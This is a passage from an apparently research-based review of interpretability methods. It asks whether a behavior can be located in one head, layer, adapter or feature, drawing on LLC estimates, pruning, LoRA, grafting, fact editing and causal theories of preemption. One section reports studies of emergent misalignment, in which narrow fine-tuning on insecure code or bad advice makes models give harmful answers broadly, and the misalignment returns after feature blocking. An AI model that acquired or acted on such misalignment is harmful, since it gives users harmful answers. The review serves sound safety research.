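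Eight curves per layer is a small sample, and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye. When they asked for only two clusters in the first layer, the algorithms grouped one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. Three further training runs provide better evidence. Clusters fitted to the first run sorted most of the new heads correctly, although in one run a previous-token head was assigned to the current-token type.

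Ablation confirmed two predictions that the researchers drew from the scores. One concerned the two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7. They had almost the same score on general text at the end of training, but 1.6 scored much higher on computer code, which suggested that it had specialized in repetitions common in code. When the researchers ablated 1.6, the model's predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

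The other prediction was about cooperation between layers. The scores of the first-layer multigram heads, measured on simple sequences alone, fell late in training, which suggested that these heads were losing memorized sequences as they began to support the second layer. The researchers tested this with path patching on head 1.5, which matches brackets, by removing the first-layer multigram heads' contribution from that head's input only. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but made little difference to unnested ones. Path patching therefore showed that head 1.5 depended on the first-layer multigram heads for nested brackets, which the scores alone could not show.

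A single head may also be the wrong unit to vary. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, two interacting subcomponents produce attention to the previous token. Each spans several heads, so varying one head changes only part of each subcomponent.

### Why separate scores need not add up

Suppose the loss is (a + b − c)², where a and b are weights, c is a constant, and training has found values with a + b = c. With b frozen, the loss is the squared distance of a from its trained value, so a scores 1/2. By symmetry, b also scores 1/2 when a is frozen. When both can move, the loss depends only on their sum. The settings with loss below t form a strip around the line a + b = c, and the strip's width is proportional to √t, so the pair also scores 1/2. The separate scores add up to 1 because each counts the same constraint.

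The opposite happens with a loss of (ab)² at a = b = 0. With b frozen at zero, the loss is zero whatever a is, so a scores 0, and by symmetry so does b. When both move, the loss stays below t wherever |ab| < √t, a cross-shaped region along the two axes. Its area shrinks like √t × log(1/t) as t approaches zero. The logarithm changes too slowly to affect the limit, so the pair scores 1/2, which can't be predicted from the two separate scores.

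| Loss | a alone | b alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b², at zero | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (a + b − c)², where a + b = c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (ab)², at zero | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (a² + b)², at zero | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An example from Ji and colleagues shows that the (ab)² case is the OR circuit again. Let the output be a + b − ab, with both weights trained to 1. If a changes by x and b by y, the output changes by −xy, so the squared error is x²y². Each weight therefore has zero complexity and zero ablation effect while the other is held at 1.

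So a low score can mean that a component does little, or that another component compensates for it. The score also depends on the values at which the other weights are frozen. In the (ab)² example, the score of a at a = 0 is 0 if b is frozen at 0, but 1/2 if b is frozen at 1.

### One weight with the other fixed or free

To see how much room a weight has, and not just whether something constrains it, take a quadratic loss with two weights. Let a and b be their distances from the trained values, and let

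loss = ½(a² + 1.8ab + b²)

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. The off-diagonal entry of 0.9 means that an increase in one weight can largely make up for a decrease in the other.

Now sample settings with probability proportional to e^(−loss), which gives a normal distribution. If b stays at zero, the loss is ½a² and a has a variance of 1. To find the variance when b is free, complete the square:

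loss = ½(b + 0.9a)² + ½ × 0.19a²

Averaging over b removes the first term, because it contributes the same constant for every value of a. This leaves ½ × 0.19a², so the variance of a is 1/0.19, or about 5.26. For weights, these two variances are the counterparts of the conditional and marginal effects defined earlier for ablated components.

The number 0.19 is the Schur complement of b's entry in the Hessian. For any component C and the remaining weights R, it is

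S = H_CC − H_CR H_RR⁻¹ H_RC

where each H is the block of the Hessian for the weights in its subscript, and H_RR has to be invertible. In the example this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. At a minimum of the loss the subtracted term is never negative, so freeing the other weights can only give a component more room.

The exact LLC misses all of this. Each weight scores 1/2 and the pair scores 1, just as if the two had nothing to do with each other. Only if the 0.9 were exactly 1 would the pair's score drop to 1/2. Practical estimates do register the overlap, because they sample at a finite distance from the trained weights. For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues give the estimate as

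½ Σ sμ / (1 + sμ)

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues μ of the Hessian and s grows with nβ and with how far the weights may stray. With s = 10, each weight alone gets 0.455, which makes 0.909 for the two. The pair has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1 and gets 0.725. Ji and colleagues use the Schur complement to prove that for any quadratic loss, a group's estimate is at most the sum of its members' estimates. The (ab)² loss isn't quadratic, which is how the pair there can score more than its parts.

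Pruning methods, which shrink a network by deleting weights, face the same choice. Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced in 1989, scores a weight of size w by

½ H_aa w²

This is the estimated rise in loss if the weight goes to zero and the others stay put. A later method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, lets the others readjust and uses

w² / (2 [H⁻¹]_aa)

If w is 1 in the example, the first value is 0.5 and the second is 0.095. The second is lower because b rises by 0.9 to offset the loss of a.

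Optimal Brain Surgeon's figure is useful to someone who wants a smaller network and will adjust the rest of it anyway. For interpreting the network as it stands, 0.5 is the better answer, because readjusting the other weights produces a different network. Li and Janson give the same reason for keeping weights fixed under ablation.

Even then, adding the diagonal scores doesn't tell you how much the loss rises when both weights are deleted. If both weights are 1, their scores sum to 1, but deleting both raises the loss by 1.9. If one weight is 1 and the other is −1, the scores still sum to 1, but deleting both raises the loss by only 0.1.

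### Susceptibilities

A more recent measure asks how a component responds to a change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define a quantity φ_C for each component C. It is the rise in loss when only C's weights move away from their trained values, so its average over samples, multiplied by nβ, is the weight-refined LLC estimate. The susceptibility of C is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes as new data, such as computer code, enter the training mix. Nobody has to retrain the model, because the rate follows from random weight changes around the trained one:

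χ_C = −⟨φ_C ΔL⟩_C + ⟨φ_C⟩_C × ⟨ΔL⟩_all

ΔL is the loss on the shifted data minus the loss on the original data. Angle brackets denote averages over samples. The averages marked C use samples in which only the component's weights vary, while the one marked "all" uses samples in which every weight in the network varies. An ordinary covariance would use the same samples for all three averages. A susceptibility is therefore not computed entirely with the other weights frozen.

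This matters for the main result of Baker and colleagues, who computed susceptibilities for individual tokens in the same 3-million-weight transformer, using the token's loss minus the average loss as ΔL. They then used principal component analysis to find the strongest patterns across heads. The first pattern, which they link to word boundaries, was nearly uniform across the heads and explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. But for a given token, the all-weights average is the same number for every head, multiplied by a factor that depends on the head. That shared term could produce a uniform pattern by itself, so the result is weak evidence that each head separately responds to word boundaries.

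The second pattern explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it is more informative because it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. When the first pattern is uniform, the second must be positive for some heads and negative for others, but these two groups need not match a known circuit. Baker and colleagues found the induction circuit this way in all four training runs.

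A negative susceptibility is interpreted as a head promoting a token, and a positive one as a head suppressing it. "Suppressing" has a different meaning here than it does for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. A preliminary comparison found no simple relation between susceptibilities and direct effects on the logits, and susceptibilities correlated only very weakly with the loss caused by ablation.

Later work uses susceptibilities mainly to group tokens. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped tokens at several stages of training. Tokens that complete a repeated sequence moved away from the rest as the induction circuit formed. A separate group of spaces and line breaks also appeared, which nobody had noticed in this model before.

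Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, sorted 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters, such as opening brackets in functions and words that start a sentence. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M. Before clustering, they subtracted each token's average susceptibility across heads, which removes most of the uniform pattern. The clusters show which predictions the model treats alike, but because each cluster is a pattern over all the heads, it doesn't place a behavior in any one head.

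Each component needs its own set of samples, which makes the method expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that covering all the heads at one stage of training costs about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

### Testing the scores against a known circuit

A small transformer with 16 heads is an easy case. Ji and colleagues tested scores computed with the rest of the network frozen in Pythia-1B, which has 144 components (128 heads and 16 MLP layers), on the task of closing nested brackets correctly. They first used ablation, probes and path patching to identify a circuit of 26 components, some of which keep track of which brackets are still open. Removing the directions that carry this information reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it at about 60%.

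They then varied the weights of one component at a time, at all 154 saved stages of training, and used only changes that nearly preserved the model's predictions. The usual sampler does not stay within that limit. In this model, it moved each weight by several times its typical size, so its output describes a damaged network as much as the trained one. Ji and colleagues also measured loss against the model's own predictions rather than the correct answers. This makes the trained weights an exact minimum of the loss, which the LLC requires and earlier estimates had to assume.

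The estimated number of constrained directions in a component depends on how strict about loss the researcher makes the sampler. The estimate kept rising as the sampler became stricter, because the curvatures range continuously from steep to nearly flat, with no natural cutoff. This supports the advice in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* to trust the order of the heads but not the values.

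The order of the components by estimated LLC is informative, since at the end of training it had a rank correlation of 0.64 with their order by zero ablation across all 144 components. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16, so an order found on one kind of input may not hold on another. In the 3-million-weight model, the final order of the scores was also close to the order from resample ablation.

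Scores for single components were poor predictors of the effect of ablating a group. The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer partly replace one another, so ablating all of them does far more damage than you would expect from ablating each one separately. Over training, the sum of their curvatures rose and fell with the sum of their separate ablation effects (a correlation of 0.71 between changes) but not with the effect of ablating them together (0.03). Their joint LLC estimate was only 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates. Small weight changes near the trained values therefore gave little sign of the redundancy that is clear when all eight heads are ablated.

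Changes over training are hard to interpret. For each component, Ji and colleagues correlated changes in its total curvature with changes in its ablation effect, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51. It was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own ablation effect with the median for all components, so most of the agreement reflects a trend that the whole model shares.

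The number of constrained directions was a more specific signal, correlating at 0.40 with a component's own ablation effect and at 0.13 with the median. But it worked mainly for components outside the circuit (0.47) and hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component's effect grows along directions the data have already constrained, so its constraints get stronger but not more numerous, as when a loss goes from w² to 100w².

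Whether a component's curvature rises or falls over training can depend on the units used for its weights. Ji and colleagues express weight changes relative to each weight matrix's typical size at the end of training. In these units, the total curvature of the first head in the first layer fell from 0.167 to 0.054 over training. In units of the typical size at each stage, it rose from 0.010 to 0.054. The exact LLC would be the same in both units, but the quantities researchers can estimate depend on the choice.

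Hybrid models give the most direct evidence of what the frozen weights contribute. Ji and colleagues combined a component's weights from one stage of training with the surrounding weights from another. They then used Shapley values to divide each change in the component's curvature among three sources. Later layers, together with the rest of the component's own layer, accounted for 44% of the change, earlier layers for 35%, and the component's own weights for 21%. Late in training, when curvature rose across the model, changes in the components' own weights would typically have lowered it. A rise in a component's curvature can therefore show that its role in the network is changing, even when the surrounding weights cause the rise.

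## What does training only a few weights show about location?

Freezing most of a network is also a common way to train one. This is called parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is its best-known method. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, *LoRA* uses

h = W₀x + (α/r) BAx

Here A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and the constant α sets the adapter's strength. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapter initially has no effect. With a rank r of 1, A measures how far the input points in one direction, and B adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix has about 151 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 24,576.

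Producing a behavior by training a small part of a network doesn't show that the behavior is located there. *LoRA* lists average scores over eight language tasks for RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. Full fine-tuning averaged 86.4, training adapters in the attention layers averaged 87.2, and training only the biases (constants that layers add to their outputs) averaged 85.2. If training a part successfully showed that the skills were located there, the same skills would be located in the attention layers and also in the biases.

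### Two weights and one target

Suppose a model's output is a + b, both weights start at 0, and the target moves from 0 to 1. Gradient descent on the squared error, (a + b − 1)², gives these results:

| Weights free to change | Final a | Final b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When both weights can change, they have the same gradient and so move equally. Training either weight alone is enough if the other stays at 0, but full training uses both. Copying only a from the fully trained model into the original would give an output of 1/2.

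The split need not be even. If the output is 3a + b, the gradient for a is three times the gradient for b, and training both weights gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Then b supplies a tenth of the change, although training b alone could have supplied all of it.

Whether training only a few weights succeeds also depends on the values of the frozen weights. For example, if the output is a × b and only a is trained, training can produce any output when b is frozen at 1, but the output stays at 0 when b is frozen at 0.

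*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) reports something similar in Ouro-1.4B, a model that can run its stack of layers several times. An adapter at layer 20 did nothing when the model ran the stack once. With four loops, it raised the model's reach, a score counted in lines, to at least 24. But when the adapter acted only in the last of the four loops, the reach was 2.6, compared with 2.5 for the frozen model. An adapter at layer 6 still gave a reach of 21.6 under the same restriction. The layer-20 adapter works only if the frozen middle layers run again after it.

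### Which changes does full fine-tuning rely on?

Grafting starts from a fully fine-tuned model and looks for the changes that matter. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, build a hybrid of the models before and after fine-tuning:

grafted weights = γ × fine-tuned weights + (1 − γ) × original weights

The mask γ has a 1 for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and a 0 for each that keeps its original value. The search for a small mask that preserves performance starts with the weights that changed most during fine-tuning and adjusts the selection by gradient descent. No weights are retrained afterward.

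In RoBERTa-base, the masks contained at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500. In the runs with more training data, the grafted models still kept at least 95% of the fully fine-tuned models' performance on every task. Their accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive was 92.4%, compared with 92.3% after full fine-tuning. At judging whether a sentence answers a question, it was 84.7%, compared with 88.0%.

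The biases behave like b in the 3a + b example. Training only the biases gave 92.4% on the film reviews. But when Panigrahi and colleagues copied the biases of a fully fine-tuned model into the original one, the resulting model performed poorly. Training the biases alone is enough to learn the task, but full fine-tuning relies on other weights.

Whether a small graft exists also depends on how the model was trained. The results above come from plain stochastic gradient descent. After fine-tuning with AdamW, a more common optimizer, no small graft performed well unless training also penalized the total movement of the weights.

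The toy example suggests one reason. Adam-type optimizers rescale each weight's steps by the typical size of its gradient. With an output of 3a + b, this moves both weights equally, to 1/4 each, so b's share of the change in output rises from a tenth to a quarter. An optimizer can therefore spread a skill over more weights without changing what the model learns to do.

A successful graft is also evidence that the grafted weights are sufficient for the task when the other weights keep their original values. The search finds one small mask that works, but others might work too. The grafted model doesn't reproduce everything the fine-tuned model does. On the question-answering task, the two models agreed on 88.9% of test examples.

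### Tracing a fact and editing it

Editing methods change a few weights to alter one fact, and researchers have used causal tracing to decide which weights to change. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a form of denoising. The researcher first adds random noise to the embeddings of the prompt's subject. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of", but only 0.001 with noise on "The Space Needle". The researcher then restores the clean outputs of a few neighboring layers at one token position. The tracing effect is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle". A large effect suggests that the restored outputs carry the fact.

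Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers identified by causal tracing. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. Their main editing method, ROME, makes a rank-one change to one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised that answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

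ROME's average edit score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Tracing suggested that many of the facts were stored outside the layers that editing methods usually change. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

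Scores so close to the maximum leave little variation for tracing to predict, and the poor results at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods and five editing goals, including erasing a fact, for which the fact's location ought to matter. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship between tracing and editing success was strongest when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noised subject, which is the condition under which tracing measures its effect.

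Hase and colleagues' explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others, just as b can produce the new output while a stays at 0. They still think causal tracing gives useful information about where representations carry a fact, but they argue that it measures something different from where changing the weights will succeed.

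Localization can still help when someone must choose several layers to train. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) uses a short calibration run to decide which of a model's 36 layers should get adapters. With 12 layers, the chosen set gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 25.0% lower than a random set and 12.4% lower than the first 12 layers. The reported gap between the chosen and random sets was 4.10, which implies perplexities of about 12.3 and 16.4. Adapters in all 36 layers reached 5.75, so the chosen 12 could not replace the full set. This doesn't contradict the result on editing, which concerned differences between individual facts.

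### One adapter, or one vector, in one layer

Some behaviors need far fewer trained weights. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as code with security flaws, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a single rank-1 adapter can cause this, citing 2025 work by Turner and colleagues and by Soligo and colleagues.

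Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They froze the original weights, trained one rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice, and tested the model on eight harmless questions. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply as soon as training began. They saw similar behavior with rank-32 adapters throughout the model, so at least two arrangements of adapters can produce the effect.

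A rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of one vector, so the frozen model must already contain most of what turns that vector into harmful answers on many subjects.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for shared components by putting the outputs of heads from fine-tuned models into the original model. Three of the five highest-ranked head positions were the same in every fine-tuned model. But shared heads do not imply a shared direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and ablated it in a copy trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, whereas ablating the medical model's own direction reduced it.

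An adapter in a different layer might have done as well, since sweeps over layers on other tasks suggest that several positions often work. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on data that implied something without stating it. In one task, the model learned to choose risky options and was tested on whether it described itself as a risk taker. In another, it saw inputs and outputs of a function with a code name and had to describe the function. A third task gave it distances from an unnamed city and asked which city it was.

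On the risk task, a single adapter in any layer from roughly 20 to 30 did as well as adapters in every layer. The best layer was 22 for risk, 2 for the function 3x + 2, and 15 when the city was Tokyo. With adapters in every layer, the model failed almost completely at describing the function, but it succeeded with a single adapter in many of the early and middle layers. The larger set of adapters probably overfitted the training data. Training more layers therefore doesn't guarantee finding a solution that training one layer can find.

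These adapters mostly added a nearly constant vector, and training such a vector directly also worked. On the function task, training with different random seeds produced quite different vectors, so more than one direction worked even within one layer.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train a vector for mathematical reasoning at one layer at a time, with everything else frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B, most of these single-layer vectors improved accuracy over the starting model, but none matched vectors trained at all layers together.

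Vectors trained at different layers produced similar gains in different ways. The last-layer vector in the Qwen model closed more than half of the gap to full training, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt of the untrained model gave about 75% of that gain. A vector added one layer earlier worked largely through the last layer's MLP and also promoted words such as "calculations". The fact that a last-layer vector can produce a better opening word is not a good reason to locate mathematical reasoning in that layer.

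At the end of the Qwen network, the average effects of the earlier vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, but only about 0.21 with that of the last-layer vector. Vectors at several sites can therefore produce much the same change at the output.

The choice of layers still matters. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested rank-1 adapters in different sets of 16 layers of a 48-layer, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On two benchmarks, adapting layers 17 to 32 gave about the same balance of safety and reasoning as adapting all 48, while adapting earlier or later sets did noticeably worse.

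*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the number of trained weights nearly constant and varied which fifth of the network they were in. In OLMo2-7B, adapters in one of the inner fifths scored 0.375 on math problems, compared with 0.28 for adapters in every layer. These comparisons show which positions make a task easier to learn when the rest of the network is frozen, but not which positions the model would use if all its weights could change.

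### When adapters and full fine-tuning behave differently

In the two-weight example, all three ways of training give the same output, but in a real model, freezing most of the weights can also change what the model learns. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When they trained it with rank-32 adapters, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same examples.

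The internal changes differed too. Drake and Eberstadt measured how the model's activations moved relative to a direction associated with a misaligned persona. In the instruction-tuned model, the cosine similarity between this movement and the persona direction was +0.17 for a rank-1 adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. The signs are less certain than the ranking, because on a second, independent direction all the values were negative, with full fine-tuning still the lowest.

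One proposed explanation is that the persona is a shortcut for a small adapter, which can lower its loss on insecure code by making the model more malicious in general, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding habit separately. The result depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice produced broad misalignment in about 19% of answers. The two methods also used different learning rates, and the evidence comes mainly from one model family. Still, the experiment shows that a LoRA result doesn't reliably predict what full fine-tuning would do.

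Drake and Eberstadt cite two earlier comparisons that support the same conclusion. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA gives weight matrices prominent new directions, whereas full fine-tuning keeps them closer to their original structure. Biderman and colleagues found that low-rank adapters usually learn less of a new subject but preserve more of the model's other abilities. The similar scores for LoRA and full fine-tuning in the original LoRA paper are therefore compatible with different changes inside the model.

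### When the rest can relearn

Suppose a researcher fully trains the a + b model, then sets a to 0 and keeps it there. The output falls from 1 to 1/2. If the researcher then trains b, it rises from 1/2 to 1 and restores the output. This differs from self-repair, in which later components change their outputs within one run while every weight stays the same.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this kind of recovery in small language models trained to find names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each neuron responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the original task.

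In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, pruning reduced the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.937 to 0.034, and two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names. That share fell from 22% to 9% after pruning and retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. The neurons that took over tended to have responded to related words already. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well.

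The recovery is clear, but the evidence that the pruned neurons held the concept is weaker. In DistilGPT2, removing the top-ranked half lowered F1 by only 0.049, while removing a random half lowered it by 0.224. The top-ranked half apparently left out many of the neurons this model needed most. The retraining data also contained the place names and their labels, so some of the recovery may have been ordinary learning from those examples. Lo and colleagues warn that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is loose.

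In newer experiments on relearning in larger models, Rao and colleagues alternated between training on harmful and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and at first a second round of harmful advice failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again, so the removal had seemed permanent only because of the difference in length.

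Suppressing one internal route during training can even strengthen the behavior. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. It rose from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter version. Steering along random directions did not raise it in either model. This may be because training adjusted the weights to offset the steering, which would leave the model more misaligned once the steering stopped.

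Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, give the most detailed account of where a blocked behavior returns. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Pushing these features one way made the original model misaligned, and pushing them the other way made a misaligned model safer. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad advice with an added penalty:

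total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (harmful change in each feature)²

The penalty applies only when a feature moves in its harmful direction relative to a frozen copy of the original model. After one pass through the data, a strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad advice, and the models still learned to give the bad advice.

With more passes, the misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. To test whether the later layers were bypassing the block, Ustaomeroglu and Qu first froze layers 21 to 32. The misalignment still returned, so changes in those layers were not necessary for it to return. They then replaced the state at layer 20 with the original model's state for each token the model generated. This eliminated the misalignment, so the later layers were not producing it on their own. The result doesn't identify a source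 within layer 20, because the state there also includes what every earlier layer added.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched layer 20 again and found other features that could steer the model toward misalignment. When they penalized these along with the original 20 features, misalignment stayed lower throughout the longer training. The original features had controlled misalignment in the model they examined, but further training could produce it through other features in the same layer.

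## When is it right to say that a behavior lives in one component?

Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked 20 features that controlled misalignment, but the misalignment came back after enough further training. Whether it had "lived in" those features depends on what the phrase means. Saying that a behavior lives in one component can mean at least five different things, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment that tests it |
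|---|---|
| The intact model needs A | Ablate or noise A while everything else runs |
| A is enough to bring the behavior back | Put A's clean output into a corrupted run |
| A is the only site | Ablate A and search for other components that can take over |
| A is the site for all inputs | Repeat the tests on different kinds of prompts and report the spread |
| A stays the site when other parts change | Repeat the tests with other components ablated, or after further training |

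The first two are the easiest to test, but neither implies the third. A and B are each sufficient in the OR circuit and each necessary in the AND circuit.

### Two causes, or one cause and a backup

These experiments rest on a theory of causation that Mueller traces to David Hume and, in its modern form, to David Lewis. In Lewis's 1973 version, an event E depends on an event C if E would occur with C but not without it. Ablation tests the second condition by removing C and checking whether E still occurs.

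Lewis held that dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation. In a standard example of causation without dependence, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment and break it. The bottle would still have broken if either one of them hadn't thrown, so the breaking depends on neither rock. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it has the same structure as the OR circuit.

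Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. This is a case of preemption, because Suzy broke the bottle but it would have broken without her throw. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes Billy as only the "back-up" cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, preemption was a serious problem for Lewis and later led him to revise his theory fairly radically.

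Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption. In GPT-2 small, the name movers correspond to Suzy and the backup heads to Billy, since the backups mostly contribute only after the name movers are removed. The fit is imperfect because some backups already contribute a little in the intact model. Head 10.7 doesn't fit at all, since it already works against the answer in the intact model.

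If a component has a perfect backup, removing the component changes nothing, so simple ablation misses both. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the first cause and miss only the backup, but this is true only if the backup is imperfect. Wang and colleagues found the three name movers by measuring direct effects, and ablating all three did little harm to the model's performance.

As of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstration that large language models contain true overdetermination, in which several components are active at once and any one of them is enough to produce the behavior. The effects of components that push the output in the same direction usually add up, so each component still has a measurable effect.

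You can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption from final scores alone. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) makes this point about the bottle: a description that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke is the same in both stories. The description also needs a variable that differs between them, such as whether Billy's rock hit. For two heads that can replace each other, that variable is what the second head adds in the intact run.

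### Recovering a hidden cause by holding the backup fixed

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who developed a formal account of causation with Judea Pearl, handles preemption by adding such variables and holding some of them fixed. The bottle story then has three rules:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle breaks if either rock hits.

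| Situation | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both throw (what happened) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suzy doesn't throw | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock still misses | No | No | No |
| Billy doesn't throw | Yes | No | Yes |

Suzy's throw doesn't show up as a cause in the second row, but it does in the third. Changing any one variable still leaves the bottle broken, but *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) lists four joint changes that keep it from breaking.

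Halpern's definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) lets us hold a variable fixed only at the value it actually had. Billy's rock missed, so we can hold it at a miss. Suzy's rock hit, so we can't hold it at a miss to make Billy's throw look like a cause. The definition therefore gives the intuitive result that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle.

In a language model, we can do the same by ablating the name movers while freezing the later heads at their outputs from the intact run. When Gong and colleagues did this, the logit difference fell far more than when those heads' outputs could change. To find the backups, we instead ablate the name movers and then test the other heads, with the name movers in a state they did not have in the intact run. We use the first experiment to find what produced the answer and the second to find what else could have.

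The restriction to actual values has a drawback when both rocks hit at once. If Billy's rock keeps its actual value, a hit, the bottle breaks with or without Suzy's, and the reverse is also true. Neither throw therefore counts as a cause by itself; only the pair does. Under the older form of the definition used in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), each throw is a cause. Formal theories therefore differ on whether one component of an OR circuit is a cause of its output.

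Freezing also creates an odd situation. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy throws well, nothing would make his rock miss, yet the miss is held fixed. Similarly, a frozen backup head receives a stream without the name movers' output but still responds as if they were working. The result can show that the name movers were responsible for the behavior in the intact run, but it doesn't predict what the model will do if they fail.

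### Why dependence doesn't carry along a chain

The output can depend on B, and B on A, without the output depending on A. Mueller retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder, and survival depended on ducking. But survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it.

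Complete erasure has this structure. Ablating the first component changes what the erasing component does, and the logit depends on the erasing component, but ablating the first does not change the logit.

Halpern gives conditions under which the output must depend on A if B depends on A and the output depends on B. One sufficient set is that A can bring about every value of B and that B lies on every path from A to the output. Mueller thinks individual neurons and heads will rarely meet these conditions, because so many paths go around them. The whole residual stream at one layer does lie on every path from earlier components to the output, but it is too large to interpret easily.

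A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can miss the earlier components that an important one depends on. Mueller examined a circuit that Marks and colleagues (2024) had found in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. The circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item, but no inputs to that feature. Mueller reran the search, scoring components by their effect on that feature's activation instead of on the model's answer. This search found layer 0 features for particular numbers, layer 1 features for sequences of numbers and layer 2 features for increasing sequences.

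The new search also returned features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the choice of prompts more than how the model counts. A description that kept every local dependency would be too long to be useful. But saying that counting happens in the layer-3 feature would leave out most of how the model recognizes a list.

### The case for testing one component at a time

It is legitimate to ask about the intact model, because people use models with all their parts working. A backup that never acts in normal use is not part of how the model normally produces its answer. Someone who wants to know what a model would lose without one head can ablate that head and report the loss, as long as the report also states that the other heads were running.

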